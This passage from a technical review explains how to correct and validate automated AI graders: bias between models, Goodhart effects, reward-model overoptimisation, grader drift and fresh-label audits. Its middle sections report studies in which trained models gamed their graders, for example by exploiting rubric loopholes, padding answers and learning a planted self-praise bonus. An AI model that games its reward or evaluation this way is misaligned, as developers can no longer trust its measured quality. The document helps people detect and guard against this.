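Fiedler recommends two checks before relying on a corrected comparison. J should be reasonably high for both models, and ΔJ, the difference between their J values, should be close to zero with a narrow interval.

In his simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the grader's sensitivity always equalled its specificity. First he kept J at 0.3 for one model and raised it in steps for the other. The error from a shared Rogan-Gladen correction grew with the gap, ΔJ. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Then he fixed ΔJ at 0.05 and lowered J for both models. Even at moderate values of J, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time, and this coverage fell further as J fell.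 PPI++, which used separate calibration labels for each model, kept coverage close to 95%.

He then tested the methods on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The graders received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the reference labels, and a third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were a company's current model and Gemma a challenger whose answers nobody had labelled yet.

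The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Gemma 4 31B as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
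| PPI++, separate | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind. The shared correction divided that wrong difference by Qwen's J of 0.53, which nearly doubled it and gave an interval far from the true difference. The result was even worse with a second grader, Mistral Large, where the correction turned −12.7 points into −33.0. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the misleadingly narrow interval, but J was so low for Gemma's answers that the new interval was almost 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

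The checks gave a clear warning in biology, where ΔJ was −0.35, but not in mathematics, where J was about the same for both models and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Because the two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, even a small mismatch was enough to produce a confident wrong result.

By Fiedler's figures, most of the error in Gemma's estimated biology accuracy comes from the grader's lower sensitivity on Gemma's answers, although his discussion stresses its low specificity. The grader accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. In the formula above, this gap lowers Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 33 points, while the difference in specificity raises it by about 5. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The grader assessed the reasoning, but the answer key covered only the final choice, so rejecting a correct choice reached by poor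 reasoning would count as a grader error.

ΔJ can miss a difference in the grader's errors between models, because sensitivity and specificity can differ in opposite directions and cancel out. In the earlier example of two equally harmful models, suppose the grader catches 83% of the second model's harmful answers instead of 80%. J is now 0.79 for both models, so ΔJ is zero. But the shared correction puts the second model's rate at 13.8%, a slightly larger error than before. Fiedler treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient, and asks researchers to report sensitivity and specificity separately. For rare harms, the difference in specificity is the more useful number.

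Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The measured gap was 2.5 points, and the true gap was 2.6. J was only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so if the grader had made errors at the same rates for both, the measured gap would have shrunk to about 0.4 points. Someone who validated this grader by checking the gap would have approved it.

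### How realistic stable error rates are

Lee and colleagues call their assumption of stable error rates "mild and realistic". Fiedler's results count against using that assumption across models without checking it, though they don't contradict the mathematics. Lee and colleagues' own tests could not reveal the problem because the error rates in those tests did not change.

The assumption is easier to defend when the same model answers similar questions and only the true rate moves, but researchers also rely on it in other cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On the calibration set, its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers applied these figures to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human-written reviews, which the calibration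 set lacked. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". If the grader were less accurate on these pairs, the corrected rate of agreement between people would be wrong, and the confidence interval would not show it.

### Correcting within groups

If group k (long answers, say) makes up a share wk of the deployed answers, the separate corrections that Lee and colleagues suggest add up to an overall rate of

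θ = Σ wk·(pk + q0k − 1)/Jk.

This would fix the earlier comparison if length caused the different false-positive rates. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless short answers and 5.5% of harmless long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 10% of the first model's answers are long and 70% of the second's are, the overall false-positive rates are 1% and 4%, as in the example. The grader flags 8.45% of the second model's short answers and 12.95% of its long ones. Correcting each figure with the error rates for that length gives 10% for both, so the overall estimate is also 10%. The developer can do this without labeling any of the second model's answers, as long as the calibration set contains enough long answers.

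The number of labels per group falls quickly as the number of groups rises. Two lengths, five languages and eight categories of harm make 80 groups, so 400 labelled harmful answers give an average of five per group. An estimate of sensitivity from five answers can only be a multiple of 20%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it corrected a grader's results separately for each product catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity estimate used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

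Crayton had a similar problem when using a separate correction for each prompt. In one comparison, the difference was 11.3 points by the grader's scores and 7.0 by the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton concludes that researchers should instead collect reference labels on matched cases from both conditions and estimate the difference directly.

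### Estimating the effects by regression

A regression needs fewer labels than measuring each group separately because it assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful short answers in English, odds of 4 to 1. If the calibration labels show that length halves those odds and that writing in Welsh also halves them, the regression predicts odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, for long answers in Welsh, even if the calibration set contains very few of them. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of model for medical tests, partly because it can treat the causes of missed cases and false positives separately. The prediction will be wrong if long Welsh answers are difficult in some way that neither length nor language explains.

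Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a general version for the UK's AI Security Institute. It covers marks and pairwise preferences, and it estimates the quality of the graded models and the habits of the graders at the same time. For marks from 1 to 10, the regression assumes an underlying continuous scale, which a set of cut-points divides into marks. An answer's expected position on that scale is

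φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2(model) + β3(grader, model).

Here β0 is the average, β1 is how generous a grader is, β2 is how good a model's answers are, and β3 is the extra credit a particular grader gives to a particular model. If β3 is zero, a harsh grader lowers every model's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. ΔJ is meant to detect a nonzero β3, which means that the grader treats models differently.

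The regression includes human experts as graders, so a researcher can see whether an automated grader favours a model more than people do. Other terms account for questions that receive low marks from everyone, questions on which one grader is unusually strict, and each grader's response to length. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate. When there are several graders of each type, the regression pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for its type, which helps when some have marked only a few answers.

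Subtracting each grader's average generosity from its scores can separate consistent bias from noise. When Dubois and colleagues did this in one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders rose substantially from below zero. The graders had disagreed mostly because they used the scale differently.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how to fit the model but not how large these effects are in real graders. AISI has released the code.

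A regression, like correction within groups, cannot adjust for an unrecorded feature, such as how subtle a violation is. The data must also include human marks, because with only two automated graders, a difference in β3 shows that the graders favour different models but not which grader is right. Because β3 is specific to one grader and one model, a developer can estimate it only from labelled answers by that model, which do not exist when a new model is finished.

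## When the measurement is optimised against or the grader itself changes

A developer can also use a grader to choose the best answers or to train a model. The mix of answers then shifts towards those the grader scores highly, including ones it overrates. In this section, S is the grader's score, where higher means better, and the target Y is the answer's true quality.

### Choosing the highest score

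Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals quality plus independent normal noise with the same spread. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5. An answer with a quality of 1.5 and a lucky error of 1.5 is about nine times as common as one with a quality of 3 and no error. The general formula appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and noise both average zero, it is

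E[Y | S = s] = s · Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(noise)).

Selecting by score is still worthwhile. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8, compared with an average quality of 2.5 if the answer were chosen by quality itself.

Choosing answers by score does not change how score predicts quality, because an answer that scores 3 has the same expected quality whether or not anyone chooses it. But the grader's average error, which is zero over all answers, is +1.5 among those that score 3. A developer who knows the formula can correct for this, but one who assumes the errors average out will overestimate the quality of the chosen answer. Grading that answer again reveals the error only if the noise is new on each run.

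### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 6 points to its score, whatever its quality.

| Score | Share of answers with the phrase | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.3 |

Above a score of about 4, choosing more strictly makes the chosen answers worse. A calibration set would hardly reveal this, because the phrase lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.70 and would appear in only about one of 1,000 randomly sampled answers.

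Errors have heavy tails if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of the chosen answers returns to the average for all answers as the required score rises. This happens because the score is the sum of quality and error, and a very high score is nearly always due to a large error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do, expected quality keeps rising with the required score for as long as better answers exist.

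In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring cases. With normal errors, this correlation falls towards zero very slowly as the group shrinks. With heavy enough tails, it can become negative, so that higher scores within the group go with lower quality. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the cases, where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about half of the cases. By this rule, selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

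Selection can do even more harm when the errors depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, and raising the required score lowers expected quality to its minimum. When quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more, expected quality still rises with the required score, even if the two are correlated.

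Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders have heavy-tailed errors, using two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings of text also found no extreme scores. This suggests light tails, but only for two fairly small models. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors probably do depend on quality. A grader that marks out of 10 can still give bad answers a 10, even though the size of its errors is limited.

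### Training against a reward model

When we choose among existing answers, a flaw in the grader matters only if it already raises the score of some of them. Training can teach a model to write answers it would almost never have written before. It makes answers that the grader approves more common, whether or not an expert would approve them, and the calibration set may contain none like them.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, which updates the model that writes the answers, or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

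As optimisation continued, the score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell, even though the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in the large model's score followed

R = d·(α − β·d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The values of α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

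Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because under the earlier formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping. Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues didn't test deliberate manipulation, which they thought was beyond the models of the time, and they warned that their curves might fail once models could do it. That warning matters more now that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

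Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Moving the model further from its starting point therefore stops helping once K reaches about log M. Raising this limit takes a lot of data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the achievable gain by only about 41%.

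### Training against a grader with a rubric

Developers also train models against a language-model grader that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team counted how many of the grader's newly credited criteria all three panel models judged unmet.

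| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the weak grader's new credits in medicine were wrong by the panel's standard, although an agreement of 83% might have looked acceptable in a validation study. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

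The team also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In about a third of them, the criterion had two requirements and the grader gave credit when only one was met. The mix of causes hardly changed during training and was similar for both graders. Training therefore seems to have multiplied mistakes the graders already made. A developer could have found these weaknesses before training by reading the grader's errors, but could not have known how common they would become.

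Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for correctness or things to avoid. The trained model wrote much longer answers, which contained more claims and more false ones.

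No people judged these answers, so the panel may share the graders' blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Still, the panel preferred the shorter originals, which is hard to attribute to the bias towards longer answers that Soumik found in some language models.

They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, it stopped improving partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's scores kept rising. But the measure relies on the rubric being right, so it could not detect the damage that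 the rubric itself caused.

### Planting a known bias

In most training runs nobody knows which of the grader's biases the model is exploiting, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a grader's scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

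The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to come across it. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner when the feature tended to occur in good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, for example, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting the bonus for it only at about step 478. A feature that is associated with quality in the calibration data can therefore be the first to stop indicating quality.

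On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Another language-model grader may fail to detect this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's learned habits happened to be ones that grader scores highly.

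The same thing can happen without any training, when a developer tunes a prompt to raise a grader's scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser found that a grader weighted certain keywords heavily. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a meaningless standard passage full of those keywords, and the scores rose. Tuning the grader's own prompt is risky too. After the researchers tuned it on 15 code directories, the grader agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

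One defence is to change the rubric during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *CARE* (2026) argues for updating the rubric as new exploits appear. Changing the rubric can close loopholes, but a score of 80% on last month's rubric may not be equivalent to 80% on this month's, so tracking progress requires a separate, fixed measure.

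### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can improve a proxy and harm the target even when the two are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the best-known case is a heart-drug trial. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

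The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, a proxy for the risk of death, also reduce deaths. It first gave patients a drug and kept those whose extra beats the drug suppressed. It then randomly assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%).

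The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions:

- The treatment affects the target by another route, in the opposite direction. The heart drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms.
- Something else influences both proxy and target. A badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death, and suppressing the beats does not repair it.
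- The treatment improves the proxy in some people, but a better proxy helps different people.

A hypothetical chatbot shows how this could happen with a grader. The chatbot cites a source in half of its answers, usually when it knows the subject. Answers with a citation are correct 90% of the time and the others 60%, so overall accuracy is 75%. The developer then trains the chatbot with a grader that rewards citations, and it learns to cite a source every time. In the half of its answers that used to have no citation, it now invents a source and builds the answer around it, which lowers their accuracy from 60% to 50%. Because every answer now has a citation, the old relation between citations and accuracy predicts 90% accuracy, but true accuracy has fallen to 70%.

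Landesberg and Narayan note that the paradox can occur even when proxy and target are highly correlated, so a stronger correlation in the original data would not rule it out. Their check with fresh reference labels caught a deliberately unhelpful model. CAST found the harm because it counted deaths among treated patients. For a trained chatbot, the equivalent is to have experts label answers it wrote after training.

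### Google Flu Trends

A measurement can also go wrong because the instrument changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013, it predicted more than twice the share that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded.

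Lazer and colleagues blamed two problems. First, Google had searched 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points, and selecting on such a noisy score probably picked some terms that matched past flu seasons by chance. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led healthy people to make more flu-related searches, so the formula for estimating flu could stay the same while the meaning of its inputs changed. Three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did, and combining the two worked better still.

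### New versions of a grader

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often successive GPT-5 models gave unsafe answers to a fixed set of difficult prompts. OpenAI had changed its graders since it first published the GPT-5 results, so the team recomputed those results to make them comparable. On sexual content, the recomputed rate for GPT-5 was 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.1. This gap is small enough that a slight change in the grader's strictness could have changed which model looked safer.

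A new version of a grader can mark more harshly and still put answers in the same order, so checking its agreement with human experts is not enough. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, calls this silent drift. It tests for a shift in severity between versions whose agreement with human markers differs by less than 0.02. Such a shift would distort the share of essays that pass a fixed mark.

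### Identical requests with different results

A grader may give different results when run twice, even if its version hasn't changed. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study whether a language model could predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They set a minimum reliability for the model in advance. The model fell short in both of their campaigns, which made a total of 52,988 request attempts, so they published an audit of the failure instead.

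In the second campaign, the model ranked ten candidate solutions for each of 100 requests. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests to the same model name, with the setting meant to remove randomness. They had required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78% did. The provider's records showed no change.

A follow-up experiment found that this was not an overnight update, although it had looked like one. Repeats matched 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days. A likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Three other providers had similar problems. When the researchers ran a model on their own server, software designed to prevent this batch effect helped only while the server was quiet. Under heavy load, disagreement rose more than eightfold.

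How much this matters depends on what the grader is used for. In the same 100 repeats, the top choice matched 95% of the time, and the order of any two candidates matched 98.6% of the time. Most changes swapped adjacent candidates that the model could barely distinguish. In the first campaign, an extreme case, the model's probabilities that a solution was correct typically moved by less than one percentage point between repeats, but its rankings of four candidates had a median correlation of only 0.40. In about 84% of the problems, all four candidates were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. More sampling would not have helped much, since the rankings never reached the required correlation of 0.90 in simulations with up to 748,000 calls.

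Zhu and Zhang say that their main results rest on 31 groups of candidates and 100 repeated requests, so the 52,988 attempts are not a sample size. They advise measuring how much a grader ordinarily disagrees with itself before setting any threshold. A pilot about 2% the size of their study would have shown that neither of their requirements could be met. The same baseline helps to detect updates to the grader, because a change between months is weak evidence of an update unless it is larger than the change between two runs on one afternoon.

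### Frozen versions, anchor sets and regrading

The simplest precaution is to freeze the grader by recording the exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and using them every time. Williams and colleagues ran the same grader prompts before and after each release. Freezing prevents deliberate changes, but Zhu and Zhang got inconsistent results when they repeated requests to a single dated version. Providers also retire old versions, although a developer can avoid this by running a model whose weights are public. Freezing also keeps the grader's weaknesses in place, which gives a model trained against it longer to find them.

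An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers, ideally with reference labels, that the developer regrades at regular intervals. Since the answers never change, any change in their scores beyond the usual disagreement must come from the grader. But small changes are hard to see. The example grader from earlier sections catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, in a setting where 1% of answers are harmful. If an update raises its false-positive rate to 2.5%, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1.6% harmful answers instead of the true 1%. In an anchor set with 500 harmless answers, the same update would add only two or three flags.

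An anchor set also cannot show how the grader handles answers unlike those in the set. If a newly trained chatbot has learned to exploit the grader, the grader's scores for the old anchors will not change. And if anchors leak into the training data for the grader's next version, they can become easier for it to grade than new answers.

In regrading, the developer runs the new grader on the old model's stored answers, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Suppose two chatbots are both harmful 1% of the time, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3% between their evaluations. The first chatbot's measured rate is 2.78% and the second's is 3.77%, an apparent increase of more than a third. Once the new grader has regraded the first chatbot's answers, both measured rates are 3.77%.

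A developer can regrade the old answers only if it has kept them, along with anything else the grader needs. Regrading puts both models on the same scale, but it does not show whether the new grader is more accurate than the old one. The comparison can still be misleading if the new grader makes different errors on each model's answers, as Fiedler found in biology.

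## Checking with a few fresh labels whether the relation still holds

Anchor sets and regrading don't show how accurate a grader is on a new model's answers, so a developer needs reference labels on some of those answers.

### Two explanations for one reading

The example grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In an old model, 1% of all answers were harmful and the grader flagged 2.78% of all answers. It now flags 4.34% of a new model's answers. The table gives two possible explanations for the increase, each for 10,000 answers.

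| | More harm | More false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 194 | 354 |
| All flags | 434 | 434 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 3.6% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 55% | 18% |

In the left-hand column, the new model is harmful three times as often as the old one. In the right-hand column, it is no more harmful, but something about its style triggers more false flags. Running the grader on a million more answers would not show which column is right, because the measured rate gives one equation with three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Any true rate is possible, since a grader that flags 4.34% of harmful answers and 4.34% of harmless ones would measure 4.34% whatever the true rate was.

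Numerical scores have the same problem. They combine scores for harmful answers with scores for harmless ones, and if both distributions can change, any proportion of harmful answers fits the data. Adding graders can help in principle. Three graders whose errors are independent give seven equations, one for each independent frequency in their pattern of verdicts, for seven unknowns (the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities). But Kohli found that language models make many of the same mistakes, so with language models as graders, the equations would give a wrong answer.

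A few labels can distinguish the two explanations. Among 50 randomly chosen flagged answers, an expert should find about 28 harmful ones under the first explanation and 9 under the second. Missed harm is much harder to measure. Under the first explanation, 60 of the 9,566 passed answers are harmful, so an expert who read 300 of them would find about two. Finding two in 300 is compatible with a true share from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

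### What a test without labels can detect

A drift test compares something observable, such as the flag rate, the scores or the length of the answers, between two periods or two models. With 10,000 answers from each model, the rise in the flag rate from 2.78% to 4.34% is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Comparing flag rates by topic or language might also show where to look.

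Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking whether the new scores fall inside the range that the calibration labels cover. They treat it as a warning if more than 5% of the scores fall outside that range, because nobody has compared such scores with reference labels. In that case, they advise reporting rankings or bounds instead of a single estimate of the level until someone labels answers with scores in the uncovered range.

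Drift tests can also miss serious changes. If the true rate triples from 1% to 3% while the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 28%, the grader can flag 2.78% of answers both before and after the change. A test on users' questions can miss a change because a new model may answer the same questions in a style that the grader overrates. Drift tests are useful for deciding when to collect new labels, but a test that detects no drift is weak evidence that the calibration still holds.

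### Causal Judge Evaluation step by step

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), uses fresh labels to test whether an old calibration still holds. It works with numerical scores, and the target can be an expert's rating of quality from 0 to 1.

1. A grader scores all of one system's answers, and experts label a random sample of them.
2. The developer fits a map f from the grader's score to the expected label. The map may never go down as the score goes up.
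3. The grader scores fresh answers from a new system. The average of f over those scores is the estimate of the new system's quality.
4. Experts label a small random sample of the new system's answers. For each, the developer calculates the residual, Y − f(S), and tests whether the average residual is zero. This is the transport audit.
5. If the system passes, the developer keeps the calibration. If it fails, they fit a new one or decline to report an absolute level for that system.

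The map in step 2 comes from isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. Suppose the calibration sample has 50 answers in each of four score bands, and the experts' average ratings, from the lowest band to the highest, are 0.30, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.80. Because the third average is lower than the second, the method merges those two bands and gives both their mean, 0.47. The overall average stays at 0.51.

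If the new system has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its answers in the four bands, its estimated quality is 0.585. Suppose experts label 100 of its answers and the residuals average −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors below zero and the system fails the audit.

The audit tests the right quantity for estimating an average, because the true average minus the predicted average is exactly the average residual.

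The map can also use other features. Landesberg and Narayan combine the score with the answer's length, then apply the non-decreasing rule to the combination. Two answers with the same score but different lengths can then have different predicted quality.

### The benchmark and the system that failed

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every question:

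- Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the calibration labels;
- the same model with a different random seed;
- the same model with a different system prompt;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- an "unhelpful" system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers.

GPT-4.1 nano graded the answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels. Across sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000 and label shares from 5% to 100%, CJE with answer length ranked 94.4% of pairs of systems correctly. When it used all the questions but had labels for only 5% of them, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly.

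Calibration made less difference to rankings than to levels. The raw scores already ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which should be easy to place. If both the raw and calibrated scores always put it last, the calibrated scores ordered about 91% of the other six pairs correctly and the raw scores about 85%.

But 95% intervals from the raw scores never contained the true average. With calibration, about 95% did, provided they allowed for uncertainty in the calibration map. Landesberg and Narayan estimated that uncertainty by refitting the map on up to 2,000 resamples of the data. Intervals that treated the map as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system.

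Three of the four new systems passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning that the calibrated grader had overrated its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful system still ranked last, so the error would not have mattered to a developer who only wanted the ranking.

An important weakness of this test is that GPT-5 is itself a language model, so the benchmark shows only that a cheap grader can predict an expensive one. If both overrate confident nonsense to the same degree, the residual is zero and the audit passes. A smaller test on programming tasks avoided this problem by running the code to see whether it was correct. In that test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points on average, even after calibration.

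Because CJE relies on a stable predictive relation, it also depends on the mix of cases in the calibration set. In a separate experiment on nearly 10,000 pairs of answers, its typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. This was partly because CJE used the grader's full scores. Landesberg and Narayan then changed the share of wins in the calibration set to 30%, while the share in the test data stayed at about 51%. CJE's estimate was then 14 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than one point.

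### How many labels an audit needs

A system can pass an audit simply because the sample was too small to reveal the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average residual of size δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

m = 7.85·σ²/δ²

labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, the numbers are:

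| Average residual to detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 4 |
| 0.10 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 785 |

The unhelpful system was therefore an easy case. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system. At this σ, 50 labels would reliably reveal a residual of about 0.08, and 200 would reveal one of about 0.04. Because they tested four systems, they used a stricter significance level of 1.25%, and at that level detecting a residual of 0.05 takes about 180 labels.

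Checking the relation takes far more labels when harm is rare. If the calibration predicts that 1% of answers are harmful and the true rate is 2%, a random audit of 200 answers will contain about four harmful ones instead of two. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 1,000 labels.

A better rule is to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval for the average residual to fall within that limit. Having fewer labels then makes it harder for the calibration to pass, rather than easier. With a limit of 0.05 and 50 labels, the 95% interval is about ±0.055, so no system could pass. With 200 labels it is ±0.028, and a system passes if its average residual is within about 0.022 of zero.

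The developer can also add the average residual to the estimate, whether or not the system passed the audit. Correcting only after a failure would leave smaller errors in the estimates that passed. In the worked example, adding the residual lowers the estimated quality from 0.585 to 0.535. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to withhold the level after a failure, because the adjustment corrects only the average and may leave large errors for particular kinds of answer. Someone who wants only the average can still use the adjusted figure, as long as its interval includes the uncertainty from the audit.

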